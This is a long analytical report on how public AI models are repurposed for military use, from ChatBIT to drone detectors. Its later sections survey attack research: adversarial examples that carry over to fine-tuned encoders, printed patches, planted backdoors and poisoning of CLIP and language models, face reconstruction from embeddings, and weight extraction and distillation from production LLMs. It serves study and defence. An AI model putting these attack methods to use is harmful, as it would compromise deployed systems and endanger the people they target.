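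Companies in this market have reason to exaggerate. Jing'an Technology, another Hangzhou firm, released what it said was a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers, then later deleted it. US officials and former analysts told the Washington Post that they doubted Chinese firms could intercept such communications. MizarVision says it tracked the American build-up against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, months before the operation that captured him, yet the operation surprised Beijing.

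### Llama and its successors in China

Public evidence of an adapted model is much stronger for text than for images. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) described a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which are under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers built a model called ChatBIT by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 13B, a downloadable language model with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

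ChatBIT is clearly a case of repurposing, since Meta's terms prohibited military use, but it falls short of targeting. GZERO Media quotes the researchers as writing that they had optimised it for "dialogue and question-answering tasks in the military field". They meant it to gather and process intelligence and to inform operational decisions. A commander could ask such a system to summarise reports about a target, but it could not find a target in a picture.

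It is unclear how well ChatBIT worked. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* highlighted a claim that it reached about 90% of the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The researchers did not explain how they had measured performance or say whether any unit had put the model into service. Military researchers in many countries publish papers about prototypes that are never used, so the ChatBIT paper shows only that adaptation was feasible and that people with PLA ties wanted to try it.

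Chinese military interest has since moved to Chinese models. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that named DeepSeek's models and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). DeepSeek releases its weights publicly, as Meta did with Llama. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one notice in which a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a system for training in cyber operations that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack".

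In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which sought AI for surveillance, command and targeting, among other uses. The requests show what the PLA wanted, but not whether a contractor delivered it, whether it worked, or whether the contractor started with a public model.

These cases are also weaker examples of "repurposing", because a Chinese company may well approve of China's military using its model. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military use. The 2019 warning was about an adversary taking a model from a company that would have refused to help, and ChatBIT is still the clearest case of that in China.

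Researchers can also benefit from a model they cannot download. Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review found that military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems for defence work. Both companies keep the weights of their leading models private, but this did not prevent this kind of reuse.

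### Object detectors on drones

In the war in Ukraine, unlike in the Chinese cases, recognition models run aboard weapons. Both sides jam the radio link between small attack drones and their pilots, often in the last few hundred metres of flight. Developers responded with software that tracks a target after the pilot has selected it, so that the drone can finish its flight without a signal. Some systems also look for targets themselves.

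Free detectors for everyday objects existed well before the war. The best known is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which Joseph Redmon and colleagues introduced in 2015. Other developers have since extended it many times. Versions trained on ordinary photographs already recognise people, cars, trucks and aeroplanes. In 2020 Redmon announced that he had stopped computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military applications and the threat to privacy.

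A small drone company has strong reasons to start with such a model and fine-tune it on footage from the front. But weapons makers seldom disclose which model they started from, and usually only an examination of a captured drone's software would reveal it. The general practice is therefore easier to establish than the origin of a particular drone's software. A system that only follows a patch of pixels chosen by the pilot may not contain a pretrained model.

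Autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, according to a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. These figures cover the whole navigation system, so they don't show how much a pretrained detector contributed. The improvement still shows why armies want autonomous navigation, and why a group with few drones might want it even more.

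Detectors of this kind recognize a class of object, such as a tank or a truck, and do not need to tell one tank from another. The use that reached the battlefield was therefore easier than facial recognition, the 2019 paper's example of the danger.

### Armed groups

Most of the available evidence on non-state groups concerns imagery. The State Department alleges that Chang Guang Satellite Technology, the Chinese company that built TEE-01B, previously gave the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, satellite images for targeting US forces. The company has denied this. If the allegation is true, the Houthis got outside help with observation, but nothing in the notice suggests that they adapted a model.

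The Houthis are also not a clear example of a poorly supported group, since Iran has armed them for years. The Islamic State fits the 2019 description better. In the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, its fighters steered consumer drones by video feed and dropped small explosives from them. They had achieved considerable military effect at low cost before the 2019 warning appeared, and they relied on people to recognise targets.

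If a small group did adapt a public model, outsiders might never learn of it. Outsiders know about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper, and about the PLA's interest in DeepSeek because PLA units issue tenders. A group that fine-tunes a detector on its own computer leaves no such public record. Investigators would need the group's computers or an intact drone to detect this, and they might keep the finding secret. The scarcity of public cases is therefore weak evidence that armed groups have not tried.

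### How much does a free model save?

The 2019 claim of high military impact at low cost is partly right, because the maker of a free model has already paid for the largest training run. ChatBIT's 100,000 records are a tiny amount of data compared with the text Meta used to train Llama. The Jamestown Foundation, a think tank that studies Chinese military sources, reports that PLA researchers credit DeepSeek with letting them run advanced reasoning on less advanced Chinese chips.

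Adapting a civilian model still takes some data and expertise. Street photographs show few tanks from above, so someone must collect and label suitable pictures for a detector trained on them. An army at war gathers such footage every day, but a small group may have little of it. Someone also has to measure how often the adapted model errs in smoke, in snow or against camouflage, though free software makes this step easier to skip.

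A simple model of the costs shows where the saving matters. Let F be the cost of developing the software, c the cost of one armed drone, p the chance that a drone hits its intended target, and h the number of hits a group wants. It needs about h/p drones, so

total cost = F + h × c / p.

A pretrained model lowers the development cost, F. This helps most when the number of hits, h, is small, because an army that wants thousands of hits spreads that cost over all of them. To that extent, the warning's focus on small groups was justified.

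The model can also raise p, and this saving grows with every hit. At the midpoints of Bondar's ranges, p rises from 0.15 to 0.75, and the number of drones per hit falls from about 6.7 to 1.3. But for recognizing faces in a crowd, the same free download can lower p and be nearly useless. With about 97% of alarms false, as in the market example above, p would be about 0.03 even if every drone struck the person it was aimed at.

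The download does not lower c, the cost of an aircraft and its explosives. If Iran used MizarVision's labels, it got them for free, but it still needed missiles that could get through American air defences. It launched three missile attacks on Muwaffaq Salti within 24 hours.

Aircraft and people move, so an attacker also needs current intelligence, which is hard to get. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports that Vantor's satellites can return to a priority site 15 times a day and deliver pictures in as little as 15 minutes. But Vantor chooses its customers, and during the war Planet Labs first delayed its pictures of parts of the Middle East and then withheld them indefinitely at the US government's request. The Revolutionary Guards had their own satellite, but a small group would have to rely on a willing supplier or on whatever others published.

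MizarVision made recent satellite pictures easier for everyone to get and use by giving them away with the analysis already done. Dahm was concerned about readers near a base who could act on a picture before it went out of date. They would need a weapon within reach of the base, but no satellite or model of their own. Similarly, someone planning to attack one person would need to know which street that person will be on that afternoon. A face recognition model can't provide this information, and a person who can may also be able to point out the target.

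## Do weaknesses in a public model carry over to systems built on it?

In laboratory tests, weaknesses in a public model usually carry over to systems built on it. An attacker who has only a public encoder can alter images to mislead classifiers built on it, without knowing what those classifiers do or what data their developers used. Heavy fine-tuning often weakens the effect. There is much less evidence for printed patterns filmed from the air, the case closest to military drone use.

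### Why a weakness can survive adaptation

The geometry of the latent space makes the 2019 argument about transfer learning more exact.

The simplest case is a frozen encoder. In the earlier example, an attacker altered photograph A until it had the same embedding as photograph C, which shows a different person. Any classifier built on that encoder that receives only the embedding gets the same input for both pictures, so it must give the same answer, whether it sorts people by name, age or uniform. Keeping the final layer secret or training it on better data gives no protection, because the encoder has already discarded whatever distinguished the two pictures.

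In practice the match is only approximate, and the developer may fine-tune the encoder. Three quantities then matter:

- η (eta) is the distance between the altered picture's embedding and that of the picture it imitates, in the original encoder's latent space.
- ε (epsilon) is the furthest that fine-tuning moves any embedding. (In the definition of adversarial examples above, the same letter stood for the size of a change to an image.)
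- L is the most that the classifier's output can change when an embedding moves by one unit.

The two embeddings start at most η apart. Fine-tuning moves each of them by at most ε, so they end up at most η + 2ε apart. The classifier's outputs for the two pictures therefore differ by at most L(η + 2ε).

Suppose a fine-tuned classifier scores each picture from 0 to 1 for "military vehicle" and raises an alarm at 0.5. An attacker alters a picture of a tank to imitate a picture of an empty field, and the classifier gives the field picture a score of 0.1. Let L be 2 and η be 0.05. If fine-tuning moves embeddings by at most 0.05, the two scores differ by at most 2 × (0.05 + 2 × 0.05) = 0.3, so the tank scores at most 0.4 and the system misses it. If fine-tuning moves embeddings by up to 0.3, the bound is 2 × (0.05 + 2 × 0.3) = 1.3. Two scores can never differ by more than 1, so this bound places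 no limit on the tank's score.

Light fine-tuning leaves the weakness in place, and heavy fine-tuning may remove it. The bound shows only when a weakness must survive, so a developer who retrains an encoder heavily has no guarantee that the two embeddings moved apart. They could have moved together.

The bound also requires ε to cover both adversarial images and ordinary ones. Fine-tuning could move adversarial images a long way while barely moving ordinary ones, which is what a defender would want. L is hard to calculate for a large network, so the bound is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

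### Attacks that need only the encoder

Researchers call these altered inputs downstream-agnostic adversarial examples, because the attacker makes them without knowing the downstream task. Two early methods were PAP, which Yuanhao Ban and Yinpeng Dong published in 2022, and AdvEncoder, from 2023. Zhou, Li and colleagues explain in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) that PAP works through the encoder's early layers, which stay fairly stable during fine-tuning, while AdvEncoder changes the fine detail of an image. Both methods supplied evidence that Feldman and colleagues lacked when they issued their 2019 warning.

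AdvEncoder still works well against undefended systems, but the damage depends on the task. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, tested it on classifiers built on 11 kinds of encoder. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images of animals and vehicles, average accuracy on traffic signs fell from 79.18% to 17.22%. On STL10, which has similar subjects, accuracy fell only from 82.63% to 52.03%.

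AdvEncoder and PAP are untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer, is harder and potentially more dangerous. An opponent might make a system classify a tank as a lorry, or classify a bus as a tank and so draw a strike onto civilians.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, presented what they describe as the first attack of this kind on pretrained encoders. The attacker chooses a target picture, and a separate network alters other pictures to bring their embeddings close to the target's. The method makes η small, but an attempt succeeds only if the classifier puts the altered picture in the same class as the target.

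Lei and colleagues tested encoders from ten training methods on three datasets. Each dataset served as both the attacker's data and the downstream task, giving nine combinations. Average attack success ranged from 60.83% to 100%. It was lowest when the attacker had only CIFAR-10 and the downstream task was classifying larger photographs of animals. In that combination, success on individual encoders ranged from 21.20% to 98.25%, so it depended heavily on the training method.

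The attack also worked on a system with no classifier. In a retrieval test, the system searched a collection for the pictures most similar to the one it received, much as a face recognition system searches a gallery. The attack's average success rate ranged from 79.64% to 99.93%, as expected from the geometry, since such a search uses the embeddings directly.

Lei and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoders together with the classifiers on STL10. The attack's average success rate stayed above 99% for five encoders, and for the sixth it fell to 84.26%, from 99.64% when the encoder was frozen. They attribute the attack's continued success to how little fine-tuning changes a well-trained encoder. But they reported this test for only six of the ten encoders, leaving out the four on which the attack had worked least well in the same task when frozen. The result shows that the weakness can survive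 fine-tuning almost intact, but it probably overstates how often that happens.

The experiments were also small. Most used ResNet18, a network with about 11 million weights, pretrained on CIFAR-10 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. DINOv3 has roughly 600 times as many weights. Lei and colleagues also tested one version of CLIP, and attacks on it succeeded 67.67% to 100% of the time, which suggests that the weakness is not confined to small networks. In all these tests, the attacker changed a digital file just before the model received it.

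The clearest comparison of frozen and fine-tuned encoders comes from a study of electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Several groups have published pretrained EEG encoders. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) attacked private systems built on these encoders to classify imagined movements, emotions or epileptic seizures. The attacker had the public encoder and 20 labelled recordings of each class, and never queried the private system.

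For three general-purpose encoders, the attack lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) by 31.78 percentage points when the encoder was frozen and by 14.02 after full fine-tuning. The attack and tasks were the same in both cases, so the difference is good evidence that fine-tuning removed part of the weakness. More than 40% of the effect remained, even though fine-tuning could change every weight.

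The fourth encoder was an exception to this pattern. Its makers had pretrained it specifically for imagined movement, the task on which Cong and colleagues tested it. Accuracy fell by 44 and 48 points in the two tests with the encoder frozen, and by 49 and 60 points after full fine-tuning. Perhaps an encoder that already suits its task changes little during fine-tuning, so ε stays small. If so, the risk would be greatest where a public model is most useful. For example, a developer of a military system for satellite images would prefer an encoder pretrained on such images, and fine-tuning might then leave most of its weaknesses in place.

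Knowledge of the task also helped the attacker a great deal. With the general-purpose encoders, the new method lowered accuracy by 22.90 points on average, while a rival method that ignored the task lowered it by 5.93. The attack still worked when Cong and colleagues took the labelled examples from one person in another laboratory's dataset instead of from the same source as the victim's data, lowering accuracy on imagined movement by 16.70 points on average. Military tasks are often easy to guess, and an opponent who expects a system to look for armoured vehicles can collect pictures of them.

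### Attacks on related encoders

In the cases above, the victim's system contained the encoder the attacker had downloaded, sometimes fine-tuned. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, asked whether an attacker could do without the exact encoder. They used up to 64 public CLIP encoders to compute a single pattern that could be added to any picture, then tested it on nine other CLIP encoders. The pattern changed each pixel by at most 12 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, three times the limit in the robin example, so a careful viewer might notice it.

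Across eight datasets and the nine unseen encoders, the average success rate was 75.6%, ranging from 57.1% on STL10 to 97.8% on a dataset with 100 classes. "Success" means the relative fall in the score, so an encoder whose accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% would count as 75%. The pattern was weaker with 16 encoders to draw on instead of 64, averaging 69.2%. Each new public model of this type may therefore help an attacker a little, even against systems that do not use it.

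Huang and colleagues also tried the pattern on four downstream systems, all vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model so that a user can ask questions about a picture. The pattern was less reliable against them. Scores fell by 4.0% to 67.3%, depending on the model and the task. BLIP2 lost more than half of its score on all four datasets, while MiniGPT-4 always lost less than 30%. The metrics differ from those in the first test, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but an attacker could not count on a given system failing.

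The attacker in this experiment did not have the victim's encoder, so the experiment tests whether attacks transfer between models more than whether a system inherits weaknesses from the model it is built on. This matters for armed forces that keep their models separate from commercial ones. Training an encoder in secret would deny an opponent its weights, but the encoder might still share some weaknesses with public models if its training method and data resembled theirs.

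### Printed patterns seen from above

An opponent on the battlefield usually has to change the scene itself, for example by putting a printed pattern on a vehicle, because they can rarely edit the image file inside a drone. The pattern must then work in whatever light, and from whatever distance and angle, the drone's camera captures it.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured how much of an attack's effect remains when its patterns are printed and used outdoors. They trained the detector YOLOv3 on everyday photographs, then fine-tuned it to find cars from above. They computed patterns to attack it, printed them, and filmed cars from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres.

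The attack that works best on digital images is not always the one that works best outdoors. On digital images, patterns on the ground around a car cut the detector's confidence by 85.51%, compared with 72.59% for a pattern on the roof. In the street, a printed roof pattern worked better, cutting confidence by 66% to 80%, while patterns around the car cut it by 57% in one test and 25% in another. Roof patterns were less dependable in a car park, where the cut was only 25% in one test.

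These figures probably overstate the attack's effectiveness. Woo and Lee measured confidence in the physical tests, and whether a fall in confidence makes the detector miss a car depends on its threshold. On digital images, a random pattern on the roof cut confidence by 29.06%, so part of the physical effect may come from covering the roof. The attacker also had full access to the finished detector. The experiment shows that a printed pattern can mislead an overhead detector under favourable conditions, but it does not test whether a weakness passes from a public model to a system built on it.

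Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, got a weaker result. They designed roof decals using only colours their printer could reproduce and details coarse enough for a camera at altitude to record. In simulation, the decals succeeded 12.1% of the time against a model that marks which pixels belong to vehicles. In the physical test, the decals had no detectable effect, but the test was too small to rule out a true success rate of up to 13.3%.

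The simulations also tested plain objects of the same size as a control, which many studies lack. Against the pixel-marking model, a grey square succeeded 8.2% of the time, the printable decal 12.7%, and a digital pattern free of printing limits 26.5%. Against four object detectors, no decal beat its control by more than 2.6 percentage points, so an ordinary tarpaulin would hide a lorry from such a detector almost as well.

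Another experiment by Shrestha and colleagues helps explain why digital results look so much stronger. When they computed a separate pattern for each picture, without printing limits, it erased 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered. When one pattern had to work for all vehicles, heights and positions, it erased 6.5%. A printed pattern also has to work across varied conditions, because nobody can reprint it for every frame of video.

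The targeted attack on encoders depends heavily on tailoring the alteration to each picture. With tailoring, it succeeded almost every time in the relevant comparison. With one fixed alteration for all pictures, average success was 76.08% on one dataset, 34.94% on another and 9.13% on the third. The near-perfect laboratory scores are therefore a poor guide to what an opponent could do with paint or vinyl.

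Shrestha and colleagues summarise earlier physical tests, which had mixed results. Du and colleagues put patterns on and near cars and reported that the attack carried over to the real world. Hartnett and colleagues found the attack substantially harder than under the conditions of previous studies and concluded that the threat may be smaller than earlier work suggested. Den Hollander and colleagues found that patterns became less effective as the camera moved further away.

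Attackers have an advantage outdoors because their changes don't have to be subtle. Most digital studies require a change too small for a person to notice, but a crew covering a lorry may not care how odd it looks, particularly if no person reviews the footage. The "iPod" label that caused CLIP to misclassify an object was plainly visible. Crude, visible alterations like this are better candidates for battlefield use than subtle pixel changes because they are more likely to work despite blur and bad light.

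To test the 2019 warning directly, researchers would design a pattern using only a public encoder, let someone else fine-tune that encoder for overhead images, and then film the printed pattern from a drone, with a plain object of the same size as a control. This would combine the methods of the digital studies above, which cover the first two steps, with those of the physical studies, which cover the last.

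### Weaknesses planted in advance

An attacker who can influence how a model is made can plant weaknesses as well as look for accidental ones. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears, such as a small symbol in the corner of a picture, and behave normally otherwise. An attacker can create a backdoor through poisoning, or by retraining a good public encoder to respond to the trigger and publishing it as an ordinary model.

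BadEncoder, a 2022 method, takes the second route. It trains the encoder to give any picture that contains the trigger nearly the same embedding as a reference picture the attacker chose. This makes η small for every picture with the trigger, and the bound above applies to the systems that developers build on the encoder. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the trigger worked 98.64% of the time on a traffic sign classifier built on such an encoder and 99.14% of the time on one that read house numbers.

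A planted weakness, or backdoor, would suit an attacker better than an accidental one. The attacker can choose a trigger that is easy to paint on a vehicle and visible from a distance, and does not need to compute a new alteration for each picture. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the model performs well whenever the trigger is absent. However, the attack works only if the victim chooses the corrupted model or data.

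Zhou and colleagues consider backdoors less threatening than adversarial examples for this reason, and say that developers can clean their training data and avoid untrusted sources. This advice is sound for a small dataset but hard to follow when a model learns from billions of pictures or pages collected from the web. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis planted a backdoor in a CLIP-type model by corrupting 300 of 3 million captioned pictures, or 0.01%.

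Training a model on more data may not make it harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor merely made the models produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared, and the result may not hold for subtler behaviour or for image encoders. Still, it suggests that an attacker may need a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, and a very small group could publish 250 web pages.

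An armed force that downloads an open-weight model usually cannot inspect its training data, because many developers publish the weights without the full training set. It therefore has to trust both the developer and everyone whose web pages the developer collected.

### Retraining the encoder to resist attack

The most direct defence is adversarial fine-tuning. The developer makes adversarial examples during fine-tuning and trains the model to classify them correctly. This tends to move their embeddings back toward those of the original pictures.

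Simpler defenses did poorly when Zhou and colleagues tested them on a traffic sign classifier. They distorted incoming pictures in 19 ways, including blur, noise and compression, to disrupt the attacker's changes. Even at the strongest settings, the AdvEncoder attack succeeded more than 40% of the time. Deleting weights from the encoder had little effect on the attacks until at least 60% of the weights were gone, and by then accuracy on unaltered images had dropped by nearly 30%. When they adversarially trained only the final classifier, the attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average. That is to be expected, since a better classifier cannot recover information that the frozen encoder has lost.

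Training the whole model on adversarial examples can change it so much that it loses the general skills for which the developer chose the encoder. In one comparison, ordinary training gave 62.81% accuracy on clean pictures, while TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, gave only about 51% on both clean and adversarial pictures.

Zhou and colleagues designed a method called Gen-AF to avoid this loss. The first stage trains the model on adversarial examples, but changes the encoder much more slowly than the classifier and penalises changes in how similar the pictures are to one another. The second stage finds the layers that contribute least to resisting attack and retrains only those, on clean pictures, to recover accuracy. In the same comparison, Gen-AF reached 68.69% accuracy on clean pictures and between 62.28% and 68.65% on adversarial examples from five attack methods.

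Published accounts disagree on whether Gen-AF lowers accuracy on clean images. Lei, Yang and Zhang, who propose a rival defence combining several encoders, write that Gen-AF raised accuracy on adversarial examples from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. The two clean-accuracy figures appear to come from different encoders. Zhou and colleagues' tables list 81.99% for an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and 68.69% for one pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Gen-AF raised the ImageNet encoder's clean accuracy by about six points.

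The gain in robustness may also be smaller than the first pair suggests. Lei, Yang and Zhang measured 46.23% on adversarial examples for an undefended model with the same type of encoder, pretraining data and task. From that baseline, Gen-AF's improvement would be about 16 points instead of 27, although the two groups may have trained their models somewhat differently.

Gen-AF can reduce accuracy, most clearly when the encoder already suits the task. Clean accuracy fell for all ten encoders that were both pretrained and tested on CIFAR-10, by 1.7 to 16.3 points and by 7.6 on average. On traffic signs, it rose for all ten. Gen-AF adapts the encoder to the new task as well as hardening it, and when the task is unfamiliar, adaptation may raise accuracy more than hardening lowers it. A developer who starts from a well-matched encoder can expect to lose some accuracy. In the EEG study, inherited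 weaknesses also seemed most persistent when the encoder was well matched to the task.

Gen-AF also weakened planted backdoors. The share of triggered pictures that produced the attacker's answer fell from 98.64% to 3.24% on the traffic sign classifier, and from 99.14% to 30.74% on house numbers. Retraining can therefore reduce the danger from an untrustworthy model without making it safe to use.

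The main gap in this evidence is that Zhou and colleagues mostly tested Gen-AF against adversarial examples made with the original public encoder or with other public encoders. This is a fair model of an opponent who knows only what the developer downloaded. But an opponent who recovers a crashed drone may be able to extract the retrained model and compute new adversarial examples for it directly, and a defence that moves the encoder's weak points would then no longer protect the system.

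## What can an attacker learn from a model it can only query?

An attacker who can only query a model can often copy much of its behavior, and can sometimes tell whose data it was trained on. Recovering the weights is much harder, and the best-known attack on commercial language models got only one layer. For targeting, the most dangerous leak is probably a stolen database of face embeddings, and keeping the encoder's weights private does little to protect such a database.

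Khlaaf and colleagues argue that leaks of this kind "render discussions on model weight publication futile", because attackers can get training data and parameters through ordinary access to a model. (Their wider case for separating military models from commercial ones does not rest on this claim alone.) The argument covers four different attacks, and the evidence for them varies a great deal:

- Membership inference tests whether a particular person or record was in the training data.
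- Model inversion reconstructs data, such as a face, from a model's outputs or embeddings.
- Model extraction recovers a model's actual weights.
- Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers, so that it behaves similarly.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Khlaaf and colleagues, for example, use "model extraction" to mean distillation.

### Who was in the training data?

Training a face model pulls each person's embeddings into a tight cluster. People the model has never seen should form looser clusters, so someone with two or more photographs of a person can compare the embeddings and guess whether that person was in the training data. In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) measured how well this works by training 180 face models on between 1,000 and about 206,000 people each. Their measure,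 AUC, is the probability that a random person from the training data scores higher than a random outsider, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

With 1,000 people in the training data, the test was almost perfect. With 100,000, the best single statistic reached 0.64 to 0.73, depending on the model, and a classifier that combined four statistics reached 0.68 to 0.80. A real attacker would probably do worse, because Öztürk and Marcel trained that classifier on people whose membership in the training data they already knew, and two of the statistics require training settings that a company may not publish.

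Some tests also exaggerate the leak. If the outsiders' photographs include more side views, their embeddings scatter for that reason alone. Öztürk and Marcel estimate that at 100,000 people this difference in pose could add 0.26 to the AUC, more than the 0.21 that membership itself contributed.

CLIP, an image and text model, links faces to names, which allows a different test. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) describes giving a CLIP model several photographs of a person and a long list of possible names. If the model picks the right name often enough, the attacker concludes that the person was in its training data. The paper reports very high accuracy, including for a model whose training data had 75 pictures of each person among 2.8 million. The attacker must already know the person's name. But someone with a photograph of a stranger could have the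 model pick the most likely name from a list, which is face recognition and much closer to targeting.

Language models leak less in this respect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to test LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). LiRA compares the target model's behaviour on a record with that of other models trained with and without it. Even with 128 comparison models for each attack, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions, and was 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion weights. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes the need to retrain comparison models as the main obstacle to using these attacks routinely.

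Hiding a model's weights gives little protection against membership inference, as Khlaaf and colleagues argue. According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026), attacks that use only a model's outputs are nearly as effective as those that use its weights.

However, this leak seldom matters for targeting. Operators keep a watch list in the gallery and can add people to it without training the model on their pictures. Learning that a company trained its encoder on someone's holiday photographs therefore does not show whether an army is looking for them. The leak would matter if a model were trained on a secret list of people, such as the staff of an intelligence service. Such a list would also be short, and models trained on few people leaked most in Öztürk and Marcel's tests.

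### Reconstructing pictures and faces

Image generators and language models can reproduce some of their training examples if an attacker prompts them repeatedly, as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), which Khlaaf and colleagues cite, shows that this is possible but rare. In that study, Nicholas Carlini, Jamie Hayes and others used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 175 million pictures, 500 for each of 350,000 captions, and recovered about 100 training pictures. They chose the captions of the pictures that occurred most often in the training data, which was public. An attacker who could not see the data would have to guess the captions.

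An attacker can learn far more from face embeddings. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2018), Guangcan Mai, Kai Cao, Pong Yuen and Anil Jain trained a network to turn embeddings back into faces, using only an encoder's outputs. In one test, 95.20% of the reconstructions matched the original photograph at a false match rate of 0.1%, and 58.05% matched a different photograph of the same person. The second figure better indicates whether a reconstruction would help someone recognise the person elsewhere.

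An attacker with a stolen gallery of embeddings may not need the pictures, because a recognition system compares embeddings. However, the attacker's encoder and the owner's encoder orient their latent spaces differently. Rubab and colleagues corrected for this in face recognition with a rotation, but they needed embeddings of the same people from both encoders to compute it.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed that requirement for text. Their method, vec2vec, starts with a pile of embeddings from an unknown encoder and a second pile, of different texts, from an encoder the attacker can run. It trains a translator between the two spaces under three conditions:

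1. Another network, which tries to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, should fail.
2. An embedding translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.
3. Embeddings should keep their distances from one another.

These conditions identify the right translation only if both encoders arrange texts in much the same shape, as text encoders evidently do. On passages like those used in training, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of encoders. On medical records the range was 1% to 100%. The attack needs no queries to the encoder that produced the database, but it needs a large database. In one test, a million embeddings gave 92% correct matches, 50,000 gave 81% and 10,000 gave 1%.

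Jha and colleagues then fed translated embeddings of 50 corporate emails to an existing reconstruction tool. For the best pair of encoders, 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the email, such as a company's name or the subject, as graded by a language model. The reconstructions did not recover the full text.

They did not test faces either. Face encoders may be easier to align, since Rubab and colleagues needed only a rotation. A watch list of 500 people is probably too small for vec2vec, but a national identity database is not. If the method works for faces, a thief could translate the embeddings in such a database into those of a public face model, then use that model on any drone or camera to recognize people in the database without having their photographs. Keeping the original encoder secret would not prevent this, so the owner should guard the embeddings as closely as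 the photographs.

Thieves may simply find personal data stored on a device. In 2022 the German security researcher Matthias Marx bought a used American military biometric device on eBay for $68. The New York Times reported that its memory card held names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq, some of whom had worked with the US government.

### Copying a model

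*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes the first attack to recover exact weights from commercial language models. The final layer of these models turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, often 100,000 scores or more. Each prompt produces one list of scores, and because each list is computed from only h numbers, at most h of the lists can be independent. If h were 2, for example, the list for any third prompt would be a weighted sum of the first two. An attacker can therefore find h, the model's width, by counting the independent lists, and then recover the final layer with further algebra.

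Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on OpenAI's models with the company's permission:

| Model | Finding the width | Recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | under 2 million queries, $1 | under 20 million queries, $4 |
| babbage | under 4 million queries, $2 | under 40 million queries, $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | under 40 million queries, $200 | under 400 million queries, $2,000 (estimate) |
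| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | under 40 million queries, $800 | under 400 million queries, $8,000 (estimate) |

They did not recover any earlier layer and saw no obvious way to do so. In LLaMA 7B, a public model they also tested, the final layer has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. They recovered even that layer only up to an unknown linear transformation. Khlaaf and colleagues correctly cite this study as evidence that attackers can extract parameters, but it does not support the idea that hiding the other 98% is futile.

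An attacker can copy a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes how researchers copied text encoders that OpenAI and Cohere sell as a service. They paid for embeddings of many texts and trained a public model, BERT, to produce the same ones. For about $200, they made copies that came close to the originals on standard search tests. An attacker can also use such a copy to design adversarial examples.

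The largest alleged case involves chatbots. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from American models over millions of exchanges since late 2024. The agencies said the companies spread their requests across many providers and used proxy services called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

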